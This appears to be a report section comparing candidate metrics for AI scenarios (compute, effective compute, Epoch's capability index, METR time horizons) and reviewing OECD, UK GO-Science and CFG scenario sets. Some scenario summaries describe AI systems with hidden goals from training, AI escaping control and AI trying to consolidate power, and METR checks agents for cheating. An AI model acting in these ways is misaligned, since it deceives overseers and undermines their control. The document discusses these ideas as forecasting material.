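AI developers have used effective compute to decide when to repeat safety tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for them after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a three-month interval for testing to catch improvements from fine-tuning, which a measure based mainly on pre-training could miss.

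Later versions gave effective compute a smaller role or none. Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept a fourfold increase in effective compute as one of two triggers for a full assessment. The other was six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. OpenAI's April 2025 revision instead covered any new or updated system that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability.

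A rough *A* is easier to justify here than in a scenario matrix, because a developer compares its new model with its own previous one, which usually had a similar design and size. An error also mostly means testing somewhat too early or too late. Even so, the estimates can be very rough. Anthropic's policy put the efficiency gain from post-training at threefold a year, but Epoch AI notes that this was an informal estimate with no stated reasoning.

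### The five tests

Effective compute does better than raw compute on the first test, adding up different causes in one unit, because it includes improvements in algorithms and data. But the compute savings from these improvements overlap, so the total depends on which ones a developer combines. Effective compute also has the same problems as raw compute with distillation and inference compute.

Compute adjusted for better algorithms passes the second test, which requires that many kinds of society could reach the same level. A country with few advanced chips could partly make up for the shortage with better methods, although less so if the best methods need large runs.

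Whether effective compute passes the third test, that the number largely determines the outcome, depends on how researchers define *A*. With a constant *A*, two models with the same effective compute can differ in capability if their training runs were of very different sizes. If researchers instead adjust *A* until equal effective compute means equal performance, the metric passes by definition, but researchers can't use it to explain where that performance came from.

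Effective compute fails the fourth test, which allows only weak or slow feedback. Better models still bring in money for more chips, and they also help researchers find better algorithms, so both *C* and *A* respond to the outcome.

Effective compute does worst on the fifth test, keeping its meaning over time. Unlike a FLOP, an effective FLOP depends on a reference date, a baseline algorithm, a scale and a measure of performance. Climate scientists have revised their estimates of the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide by no more than a fifth, whereas credible estimates of the yearly gain in AI efficiency differ several-fold. Scenario writers could reduce this problem as climate researchers do, by publishing the inputs along with the label. If a scenario listed its raw compute, its assumed *A* and the baseline for that *A*, later researchers could recalculate its effective compute when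 the estimates changed.

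## Could a score of what AI systems can do serve instead?

Training compute and effective compute both measure what goes into an AI system, but the system's effects on society depend on what it can do. A bank that wants to replace some of its programmers and a gang that wants to hack the bank both need a model that writes good code, however much compute was used to train it. A capability score would also reflect GPT-5's improvement despite its smaller training run, because it rises whatever the source of the gains.

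The nearest equivalent to such a score in climate research is a global warming level. Much as impact researchers study a 2 °C world, an economist could study a world in which AI systems do a month of programming unaided, without knowing how much compute that took. The score also would not specify when AI systems reach that level or under what policy.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures how long a task can get before a system fails more than half the time.

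### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark distinguishes models only within a limited range. The earliest GPT models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the index to join such benchmarks into one long scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

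score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope *α* is high if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, so that models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a narrow range of *C*.

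The table applies the formula to three OpenAI models. The harder benchmark is invented, with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

| Model | Capability (*C*) | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

The same gap of 0.56 between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is barely visible on the easy benchmark and very large on the hard one.

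Researchers know only the scores, so they have to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on their 38 benchmarks and found the values that best reproduced those scores. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. This method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks.

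The zero and the step size of the scale are conventions. The formula depends only on *α*(*C* − *D*), so anyone can add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes, without changing any predicted score. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. If they had multiplied every capability by 10 and added 100, GPT-5's capability would have been 126.5 and GPT-4.5's 120.9. GPT-5's capability is 27% higher than GPT-4.5's on the original scale and 5% higher on the new one, so neither percentage means anything. Comparisons between gaps are safer. On both scales, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 is 1.14 times GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4. But this ratio still depends on the S-shaped curve, because another curve could keep the models in the same order and space them differently.

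Ho and colleagues calculated capability scores without using dates, yet the scores of frontier models rose in nearly a straight line over time. Around April 2024, growth increased from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The single score also predicts individual benchmark results fairly well. It accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25.

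Epoch AI now publishes the index with larger numbers. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. The method has also changed. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is measured. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether the result is right. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average,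 to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long.

An AI agent, which is a model with software tools that let it act, then tries each task six times. Reviewers check for cheating, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the length of the task. The curve has the form

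*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* determines how quickly success falls off. With a horizon of 2 hours and a *β* of 1, an agent would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR's curve is the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, with the logarithm of human time in place of the benchmark's difficulty. But Ho and colleagues infer difficulty from AI models' results, whereas METR measures it by how long people take, before any model tries the task. A horizon of 8 hours is therefore much easier to explain to a minister than a score of 166.

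People often misread the number. A horizon of 8 hours refers to tasks that take people 8 hours, not to how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

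### Can the tasks still measure the strongest models?

Horizons have grown very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year.

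The tasks became too easy to measure the newest models precisely. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because a model that passes almost every task gives little evidence of where it would start to fail. METR (2026) had expanded the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them were 8 hours or longer, and people had been timed on just five of those. By February, METR (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The results also became more sensitive to choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

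*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update, which includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. These additions make the measure usable again for now. But if horizons keep growing tenfold a year, METR will have to replace one-week tasks with ten-week tasks by the end of 2027, and it would need to pay several experts for ten weeks each to time just one.

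*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anything from 17 to 92 hours. That range makes the horizon an awkward label for a scenario, although at the current pace a factor of 2.3 amounts to only about four months of progress. For a scenario that runs to 2040, the rate of growth is a far larger source of uncertainty.

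Tasks that take people ten times longer are also not always harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Scenario writers who space their rows at 1, 10 and 100 hours can't assume that the steps are equally difficult.

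### One ability or many?

A single score makes sense only if AI systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the two extremes as statistical models. In one, every benchmark measures a separate ability, and in the other, they all measure the same general ability with some error.

Most of the evidence is closer to the second extreme. Researchers test the idea with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why many measurements rise and fall together. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single component explained 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' scores and was more than five times as strong as chance would be likely to produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large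 language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies that give weaker support for a single factor. In one, a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation. The other, which covered only 29 models, found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

Comparison with METR's results also supports a general ability. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their scores and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation, while the typical single benchmark managed 62%. In minutes, the formula is

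time horizon = e<sup>3.69*C* − 4.58</sup>

For GPT-5 this gives about 3 hours, not far from METR's 2 hours 17 minutes.

These percentages may somewhat overstate how much the abilities have in common. If the benchmarks overlap, a strong common factor partly reflects the choice of tests, as the study of 156 models points out. Improvement over time can also create a common factor. Among schoolchildren of all ages, those who run faster also tend to read better, because both abilities improve with age. Similarly, newer AI models are better at most things than older ones, so a sample that covers several years will show a strong general factor even if the abilities are quite separate. This is less of a problem for the 79.4% figure because it comes from a snapshot of frontier models.

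By contrast, horizons varied widely in METR's comparison across domains. In 2025, those of leading models ranged from about two minutes for operating a computer through its screen to about twelve hours for science questions, a 360-fold difference. Doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 20 months, so the horizon in the fastest-improving domain grows by the same factor in one year as the horizon in the slowest does in eight. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

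The two findings are compatible because factor analysis concerns differences between models, while METR's comparison concerns differences between tasks. Factor analysis can find a single factor even if every model is much worse at using a computer than at answering science questions. An employer choosing among this year's models can rely on that general factor, but a scenario writer needs to know which kinds of work AI can do in a given year. For that, the differences between tasks matter at least as much.

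### Two systems with the same score

An index with two benchmarks shows what a single score can hide. One tests software engineering and the other tests office work, such as entering invoices and handling insurance claims on a computer. Both have a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1.

| System | Software engineering | Office work | Capability (*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 2.41 |
| B | 30% | 90% | 2.41 |

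The two benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope, so the formula must predict the same result on both. Its best fit is 60%, the average, which corresponds to a *C* of 2 + ln(0.6/0.4), or 2.41. That prediction is wrong by 30 percentage points on every result in the table.

System A could do much of the work of programmers and security researchers. It would make cyberattacks cheaper, and AI developers could use it to build its successor, but most clerks would keep their jobs. System B would threaten those jobs within a few years but do little to speed up AI research. An economist forecasting clerical employment and an official worried about cyberattacks on hospitals would learn very little from a score of 2.41.

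Real frontier models are more alike than this, but their strengths still differ. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Fable leads in software engineering, by 167 to 164, while Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in older models. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted and worse on one that involves images, while several of Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

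These differences are small partly because the leading developers train their models for similar purposes. Scenario writers can't assume this will still be true in 2040. A government that funds AI mainly for weapons or for elderly care might produce systems with profiles very different from those of today's commercial models.

Publishing several scores is the obvious remedy, but each extra score adds an axis, which a common metric is supposed to avoid. Epoch AI already publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the OECD rates AI on nine indicators.

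### From test results to real work

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe how benchmarks become less useful as test questions leak into training data and developers optimise for the tests they know people watch. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Some benchmarks are also flawed from the start. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that of eight benchmarks Epoch AI had just reviewed, one passed, three were flawed and four had published too little information to judge.

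Some kinds of work are also much easier to train for than others. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and cautioned that the same acceleration may not have occurred in other work. METR's November update included tasks requiring judgement, and models did poorly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

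Data from inside AI companies suggests that AI systems do much worse on ordinary work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's own research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of two or three hours, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks.

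The gap is wider at higher success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with those implied by the same models' index scores. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison depends on converting index scores into time horizons, and this conversion is least certain for the strongest models. People may also ask an agent to do things that nobody could do, which would lower its success rate at work but not on METR's tasks. The gap would probably still be substantial even if these problems accounted for a large part of it.

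The makers of both measures accept much of this criticism. METR compares its tasks to the work of a new hire who knows nothing about the project, and notes that most jobs are messier and harder to score. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when reviewers judge the whole result than when a program checks it. Ho and colleagues concede that benchmarks often lack realism and probably favour mathematics and reasoning. They reply that their method works with any set of benchmarks, so users who distrust the current selection can replace or reweight the benchmarks, as long as enough models have been tested on each one.

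A constant gap between performance on test tasks and real tasks would be fairly harmless for a scenario label. If agents could always handle real tasks a tenth as long as test tasks, a writer could divide by ten. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's results would predict. A few months of data from one company isn't enough to show this, but if the gap is growing, the same label would represent less and less real work over time.

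### Capability and the five tests

A capability score is best at adding up the effects of different causes. Better chips, cleaner data, new algorithms, distillation and longer reasoning all count in the same unit, to the extent that they improve results. Its weakness is in how it weights each kind of result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its influence on the index, even though the models would be the same.

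Many kinds of society could also reach a given score, including some that could never afford the largest training runs. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. A country with no frontier developer could therefore be less than a year behind the best closed models.

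An AI system's score largely determines its results on other benchmarks. It determines much less about the effects on jobs or security, partly because these depend on how people use AI. The storylines can cover how people use AI, so this dependence is not a defect in the score. Flood damage also depends on where people build their houses. But a single score also leaves out the difference in what systems A and B can do, which belongs on the technical axis.

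Capability clearly fails the test of weak or slow feedback, because METR's tasks represent programming and machine learning, the work that produces better AI. A METR study suggests that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, which makes the evidence hard for outsiders to assess. But even if the effect is much smaller, the feedback would be far quicker than that from warming to emissions.

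The time horizon keeps its meaning over time better than the index does. People will still understand an hour of expert work in 2040, though experts may work faster by then and the tasks will have changed. The index has no comparable unit, and its scores can change after publication. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while Mantell and Stewart put it at 166.

Both organisations publish their data, so researchers can recalculate old results when a method changes. New tasks are harder to handle because someone has to run the old models on them. When METR expanded its task set in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

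## What do published AI scenario sets use to organise themselves?

None of the AI scenario sets examined uses a single metric the way climate researchers have used radiative forcing. Most describe each future with a list of scores or yes-or-no answers, and many of those lists combine what AI systems can do with how people respond. The OECD's set comes closest to a common metric, because it puts four technical trajectories on a scale of time horizons.

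### Four trajectories and no societies

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. The scenarios use information available up to October 2025.

Each scenario rates the best AI systems of 2030 on nine indicators, from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024, AI scored 2 or 3 on all nine. Those scores stay the same in the scenario where progress stalls. In the scenario where progress accelerates, AI reaches 5 on everything except physical manipulation and robotics, where it reaches 4.

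Society appears in these scenarios mainly as something that might affect AI progress. Progress might stall because of technical limits, falling investment, public caution or government policy, and the OECD adds that technical limits could coincide with high investment and broad public acceptance. The same trajectory could therefore occur in many kinds of society, as the second of the five tests requires. The OECD scenarios provide the rows of the scenario matrix (trajectories of AI progress) but not the columns (kinds of society).

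It gives no probabilities. The experts consulted for it mostly expected AI in 2030 to match the scenarios in which progress slows or continues, but all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

The four scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates. Eight variants drop that assumption. Two of them start from the scenario in which progress continues:

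| Indicator | Progress continues | Forgetful AI | Digital-only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Creativity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Judging its own reasoning | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Vision | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Physical manipulation | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The OECD does not add up the scores, but Forgetful AI and Digital-only AI would both total 30, much like the two invented systems that shared a capability score. Forgetful AI can work in a warehouse but can't retain anything new it learns on the job, while Digital-only AI learns well but is little use outside a computer.

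### One scale for four trajectories

The OECD also expressed its scenarios in "a common metric of task length". It took METR's 2025 estimates of time horizons in seven kinds of task and extended each to mid-2030, using a different rule for each scenario. For software engineering, it started from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes, with a doubling time of seven months.

| Scenario | Rule | Time for four doublings | Software horizon in mid-2030 |
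|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | The horizon doubles once and then stays the same | Never happens | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 43 months | 2 days |
| Progress continues | The doubling time stays the same | 28 months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 24 months | More than a month |

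The third column assumes that the first doubling takes seven months. The rules' effects compound. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months, so the rule, taken literally, gives an infinite horizon in about mid-2031.

The OECD calls the 10% reduction "relatively arbitrary" and reports how the timing changes with other values. AI would reach the level of the fastest scenario in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time, in 2034 if it took 3% less, and in 2037 with no reduction.

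The OECD caps its projections at one month because it assumes that the time horizon stops being a useful indicator of capability at that length. The cap avoids the infinite horizon, but the scale then can't separate the highest scenarios. In mathematics and computer use, for example, AI passes one month both when progress continues and when it accelerates, so only the indicator scores and the narratives distinguish the two scenarios.

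Each OECD scenario also has seven horizons in the same unit, which the OECD does not combine into a single number. In the scenario where progress slows, the 2030 horizon is 2 days for software, 10 hours for driving and 1 hour for navigating websites.

The lengths are also easy to misread because the OECD counts a day as 24 hours of work. Its one-month limit is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. The "24 days" in the table are therefore 576 hours of work, or more than 14 forty-hour weeks. A reader who assumed eight-hour days would underestimate that length by a factor of three.

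### A stalled future that had already passed

The OECD's lowest trajectory has AI managing four-hour software tasks in 2030. According to Sarma and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that mark in December 2025, two months before the OECD published. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), puts the horizon at 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD published. Faisal reports that it had reached a working week by November.

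A working week is about 40 hours, and the OECD's "2 days" are 48. Within nine months of publication, AI had therefore passed the OECD's 2030 software horizon for stalled progress and nearly reached its horizon for slowed progress. METR changed its tasks, so the measurements are not strictly comparable, but the gap between 4 hours and 40 is too large for that to explain. The other six horizons and the low scores for robotics may have proved more accurate.

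An absolute unit helps here because anyone can see that the number of hours in the OECD's scenario is out of date. If the OECD had written only that progress "largely halts", readers could have argued about whether the scenario was still possible.

### Five futures on six axes

GO-Science wrote its scenarios so that British government departments could test their policies against them. It describes each future with a score from 1 to 5 on six axes:

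- capability
- distribution and access, meaning how many companies and countries develop the best models and who can use them
- security, which includes both misuse and AI systems that escape control
- adoption
- labour displacement
- global cooperation

GO-Science first used this method for a set it developed in 2023. That set had five axes with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 set, GO-Science separated labour displacement from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs.

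The five new scenarios fall into three trajectories of capability:

| Trajectory | AI in 2030 | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Progress continues | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Progress takes off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off |

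This set resembles the climate matrix more than the OECD's does, because it places different societies at the same level of technology. It also leaves out any new action by the UK government, much as the SSPs leave out climate policy, so that departments can add their own policies. The storylines still include other governments' choices. In Augmented Growth, for instance, allied countries agree on safety standards.

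Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, and GO-Science describes their AI in almost the same words. In both, the AI writes nearly all code and does well-defined tasks as well as a competent human assistant, but struggles with open-ended work. Progress slows in Slow Burn because developers run short of compute and good data and reach the limits of current designs, and in Open Frontier because geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips.

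The two societies then differ sharply. Open Frontier scores 5 for access, against 3 in Slow Burn, because open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones and many countries compete at the frontier. It scores 2 for security, against 4 in Slow Burn, because attackers use the same widely available models and defenders mostly can't keep up. People also adopt AI more widely in Open Frontier, and more of them lose their jobs to it. A minister couldn't tell from the capability score alone which of these societies to prepare for.

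The comparison is still less controlled than one along a row of the climate matrix. Several axes change together, so readers can't tell how much of the worse security comes from open models and how much from conflict between countries.

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios differ mainly in their effects on work. In both, AI can automate most tasks that someone working remotely could do. In Augmented Growth, law, public attitudes and a shortage of compute keep people involved in most tasks, and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, companies push people out of most tasks and many office workers lose their jobs.

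Take-Off is the only scenario in its trajectory, so the set shows very capable AI under only one set of social conditions. The United States controls the leading systems, China is close behind, and both neglect safety as they race. The systems control important infrastructure and have hidden goals they picked up in training. Because there is no version of Take-Off with more cooperation or slower adoption, readers can't tell whether the danger comes from the technology or from the race.

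Part of the reason may be GO-Science's stated assumption that more capable AI generally leads to more adoption, because it is more reliable and has more uses. GO-Science acknowledges that law, culture or limited access could break this link. Climate researchers made the opposite assumption when they designed their matrix.

The scores also have no fixed meaning, because GO-Science sets the ends of each axis relative to the present and to what is plausible by 2030. A capability score of 1 still means AI that is substantially better than that of mid-2026, but a 1 in a future edition would mean something else. The name of the "High" climate scenario has the same weakness.

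### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, started its 2025 scenarios from 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. It kept nine that it judged reasonably independent of one another and gave each a yes-or-no definition. One is whether AI agents speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold. Others are whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, China and the European Union, have signed a binding agreement to restrict powerful models.

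Nine yes-or-no questions have 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 possible sets of answers. CFG narrowed these down by judgement, first looking at pairs and triplets of answers and then grouping what was left into about ten stories. For example, it removed the quarter of combinations that had a US–China arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not treat AI as urgent enough.

CFG left out the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. That is a sensible way to choose warnings, but the set can't show whether open models lead to misuse. A combination missing from CFG's set may still be possible, whereas an empty cell in the climate matrix usually means that modellers tried and failed to produce a scenario.

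CFG names the SSPs as one of its influences. It took from them the practice of starting with a list of driving forces, and a reminder to consider inequality and the quality of government. Both come from the storyline half of the climate framework. CFG's nine questions mix technology with politics, and none serves as a common metric.

CFG's *The future of AI* reduces the nine questions to two for its readers. The first is whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and the second is whether one dominant actor or several develop advanced AI. The answers allow four combinations, but CFG has five main scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off). At least two scenarios must share a combination, so the two questions alone can't distinguish all five. Each scenario also has two endings.

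### What CFG's numbers add

After writing the stories, CFG added two measures to make the stories easier to compare. One is the compute of the largest training run each year. The other is the best score on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of seven machine learning research tasks. A score of 0 matches the starting solution, and 1 matches a strong reference solution. Training compute at first grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, then grows more slowly in every scenario.

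The numbers describe the scenarios but do not define them. CFG warns that capability growth and compute are "not directly correlated" across the set, and Plateau is a clear example. In 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI starts a training run with five times as much compute as any public model. The two endings depend on what this run achieves, so compute can't explain the difference between them. In one, the new model is only slightly better and investors lose interest. In the other, the run produces reliable agents, a rival openly releases a similar model, and criminals use that model for a wave of cyberattacks.

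The benchmark has a similar problem with Take-off. The scenario's two endings, The Cognitive Revolution and Loss of Control, have identical RE-Bench scores from 2029, although AI systems try to consolidate power in the second. How well AI can do research does not show whether its developers can control it. CFG covers control with a separate question about alignment.

Experienced scenario writers readily imagined very different worlds with the same compute or the same benchmark score. Their stories are invented, so they are not evidence about how AI will behave.

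CFG and GO-Science also disagree about how much job losses depend on the technology itself. CFG dropped job losses from its list because it thinks they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems are. GO-Science gives job losses their own axis and describes two societies where similar AI has opposite effects on employment. If CFG is right, a capability metric would predict much of what happens to jobs, whereas GO-Science's view would leave most of that to the storyline.

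### The share of work that machines do

Economists often describe automation by the share of tasks that machines do. In the simplest models, every task accounts for an equal part of spending, so if machines do 40% of the tasks, the machines' owners earn 40% of the income. Capital's share of income, which national statistics already measure, can then stand in for the share of tasks.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) used this approach in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, which adds AI to DICE, a widely used integrated assessment model. AI speeds up innovation and automates more tasks, which raises capital's share of income. They compared two futures. In one, AI resembles earlier information technology, and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% a year by 2100.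 Without AI, growth in the model slows to 1.8%.

Ye and colleagues then combined both futures with three climate policies, which makes a small scenario matrix. The table shows how much of AI's economic gain the resulting climate costs cancel out:

| Climate policy | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Weak policy, as at present | About a fifth | About a quarter |
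| Best carbon tax for overall welfare | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Warming limited to 2 °C | 10.6% | 3.0% |

Under weak policy, the scenario with more powerful AI loses a larger share of its gains than the one with less powerful AI, because faster growth nearly doubles emissions in 2100 compared with a world without AI. With a good carbon tax, it loses a smaller share, a reversal that appears only when the scenarios vary both AI and policy.

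But the columns are labelled by economic growth, an outcome that depends on how many companies adopt AI, how quickly they reorganise and what governments allow, as well as on what the technology can do. These labels suit a study of the climate, which growth affects. An economist who wants to know how AI affects growth can't use these scenarios, because they already assume how much growth there will be.

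The share of automated tasks has a milder version of the same problem. It can mean the share that AI could do, which describes the technology, or the share that employers have automated, which also describes society. Suppose AI could do 60% of the tasks in two countries, but strict liability laws in one hold actual automation to 20%. The countries would be in the same row of a matrix based on what AI could do, but in different rows if the matrix used actual automation.

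AI researchers seem to expect a long delay between machines becoming able to do all human work and employers using them for it. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, the median estimate was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines. The wording of such questions can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, and AI has advanced a great deal since the survey, but wording alone can't easily explain a gap of 69 years.

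The share of tasks that AI could do would pass some of the five tests. It counts every technical cause of automation in one unit, and many kinds of society could reach the same level. It is also closer to wages and employment than FLOP or a benchmark score. It is harder to measure, because someone has to list the tasks in an economy, weight them and judge which ones AI can do. The list also changes as old jobs disappear and new ones emerge, so 50% of the tasks of 2025 is not the same as 50% of the tasks of 2040. AI research is also one of the tasks, so a higher share could quickly lead to a still higher one.

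### Scenarios of AI and emissions

Even research teams that study AI's effect on the climate still choose their own scenario axes instead of borrowing the climate framework. *Scenario-based forecasting of the global energy demand and carbon footprint* (Turkay, Pehlivan and colleagues, 2026), for example, varies the size of AI models, how people deploy them and where the electricity comes from. Two years earlier, *Our Nature commentary on AI scenarios, out today* (Koomey, 2024) had summarised a call for a standard set of scenarios for the emissions that AI causes or prevents.

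The 2026 preprint *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* organises its scenarios along three dimensions: AI growth, climate policy and AI policy. The researchers asked experts how AI might change factors such as electricity demand, renewable energy costs and how much people travel, then ran the answers through an integrated assessment model. Across the scenarios, total carbon dioxide emissions up to 2040 ranged from 1.4% lower to 11% higher than they would be without AI's effects.

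The supplement to *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* gives the inputs for four scenarios. Two of them appear below, with AI's electricity use as a percentage of the world's total consumption in 2024:

| Scenario | AI's electricity use in 2040 | Change in cost of renewables by 2040 | Change in cost of nuclear power by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Race | 26.9% | −40.2% | −18.5% |
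| Climate-misaligned AI | 26.9% | −1.7% | −0.65% |

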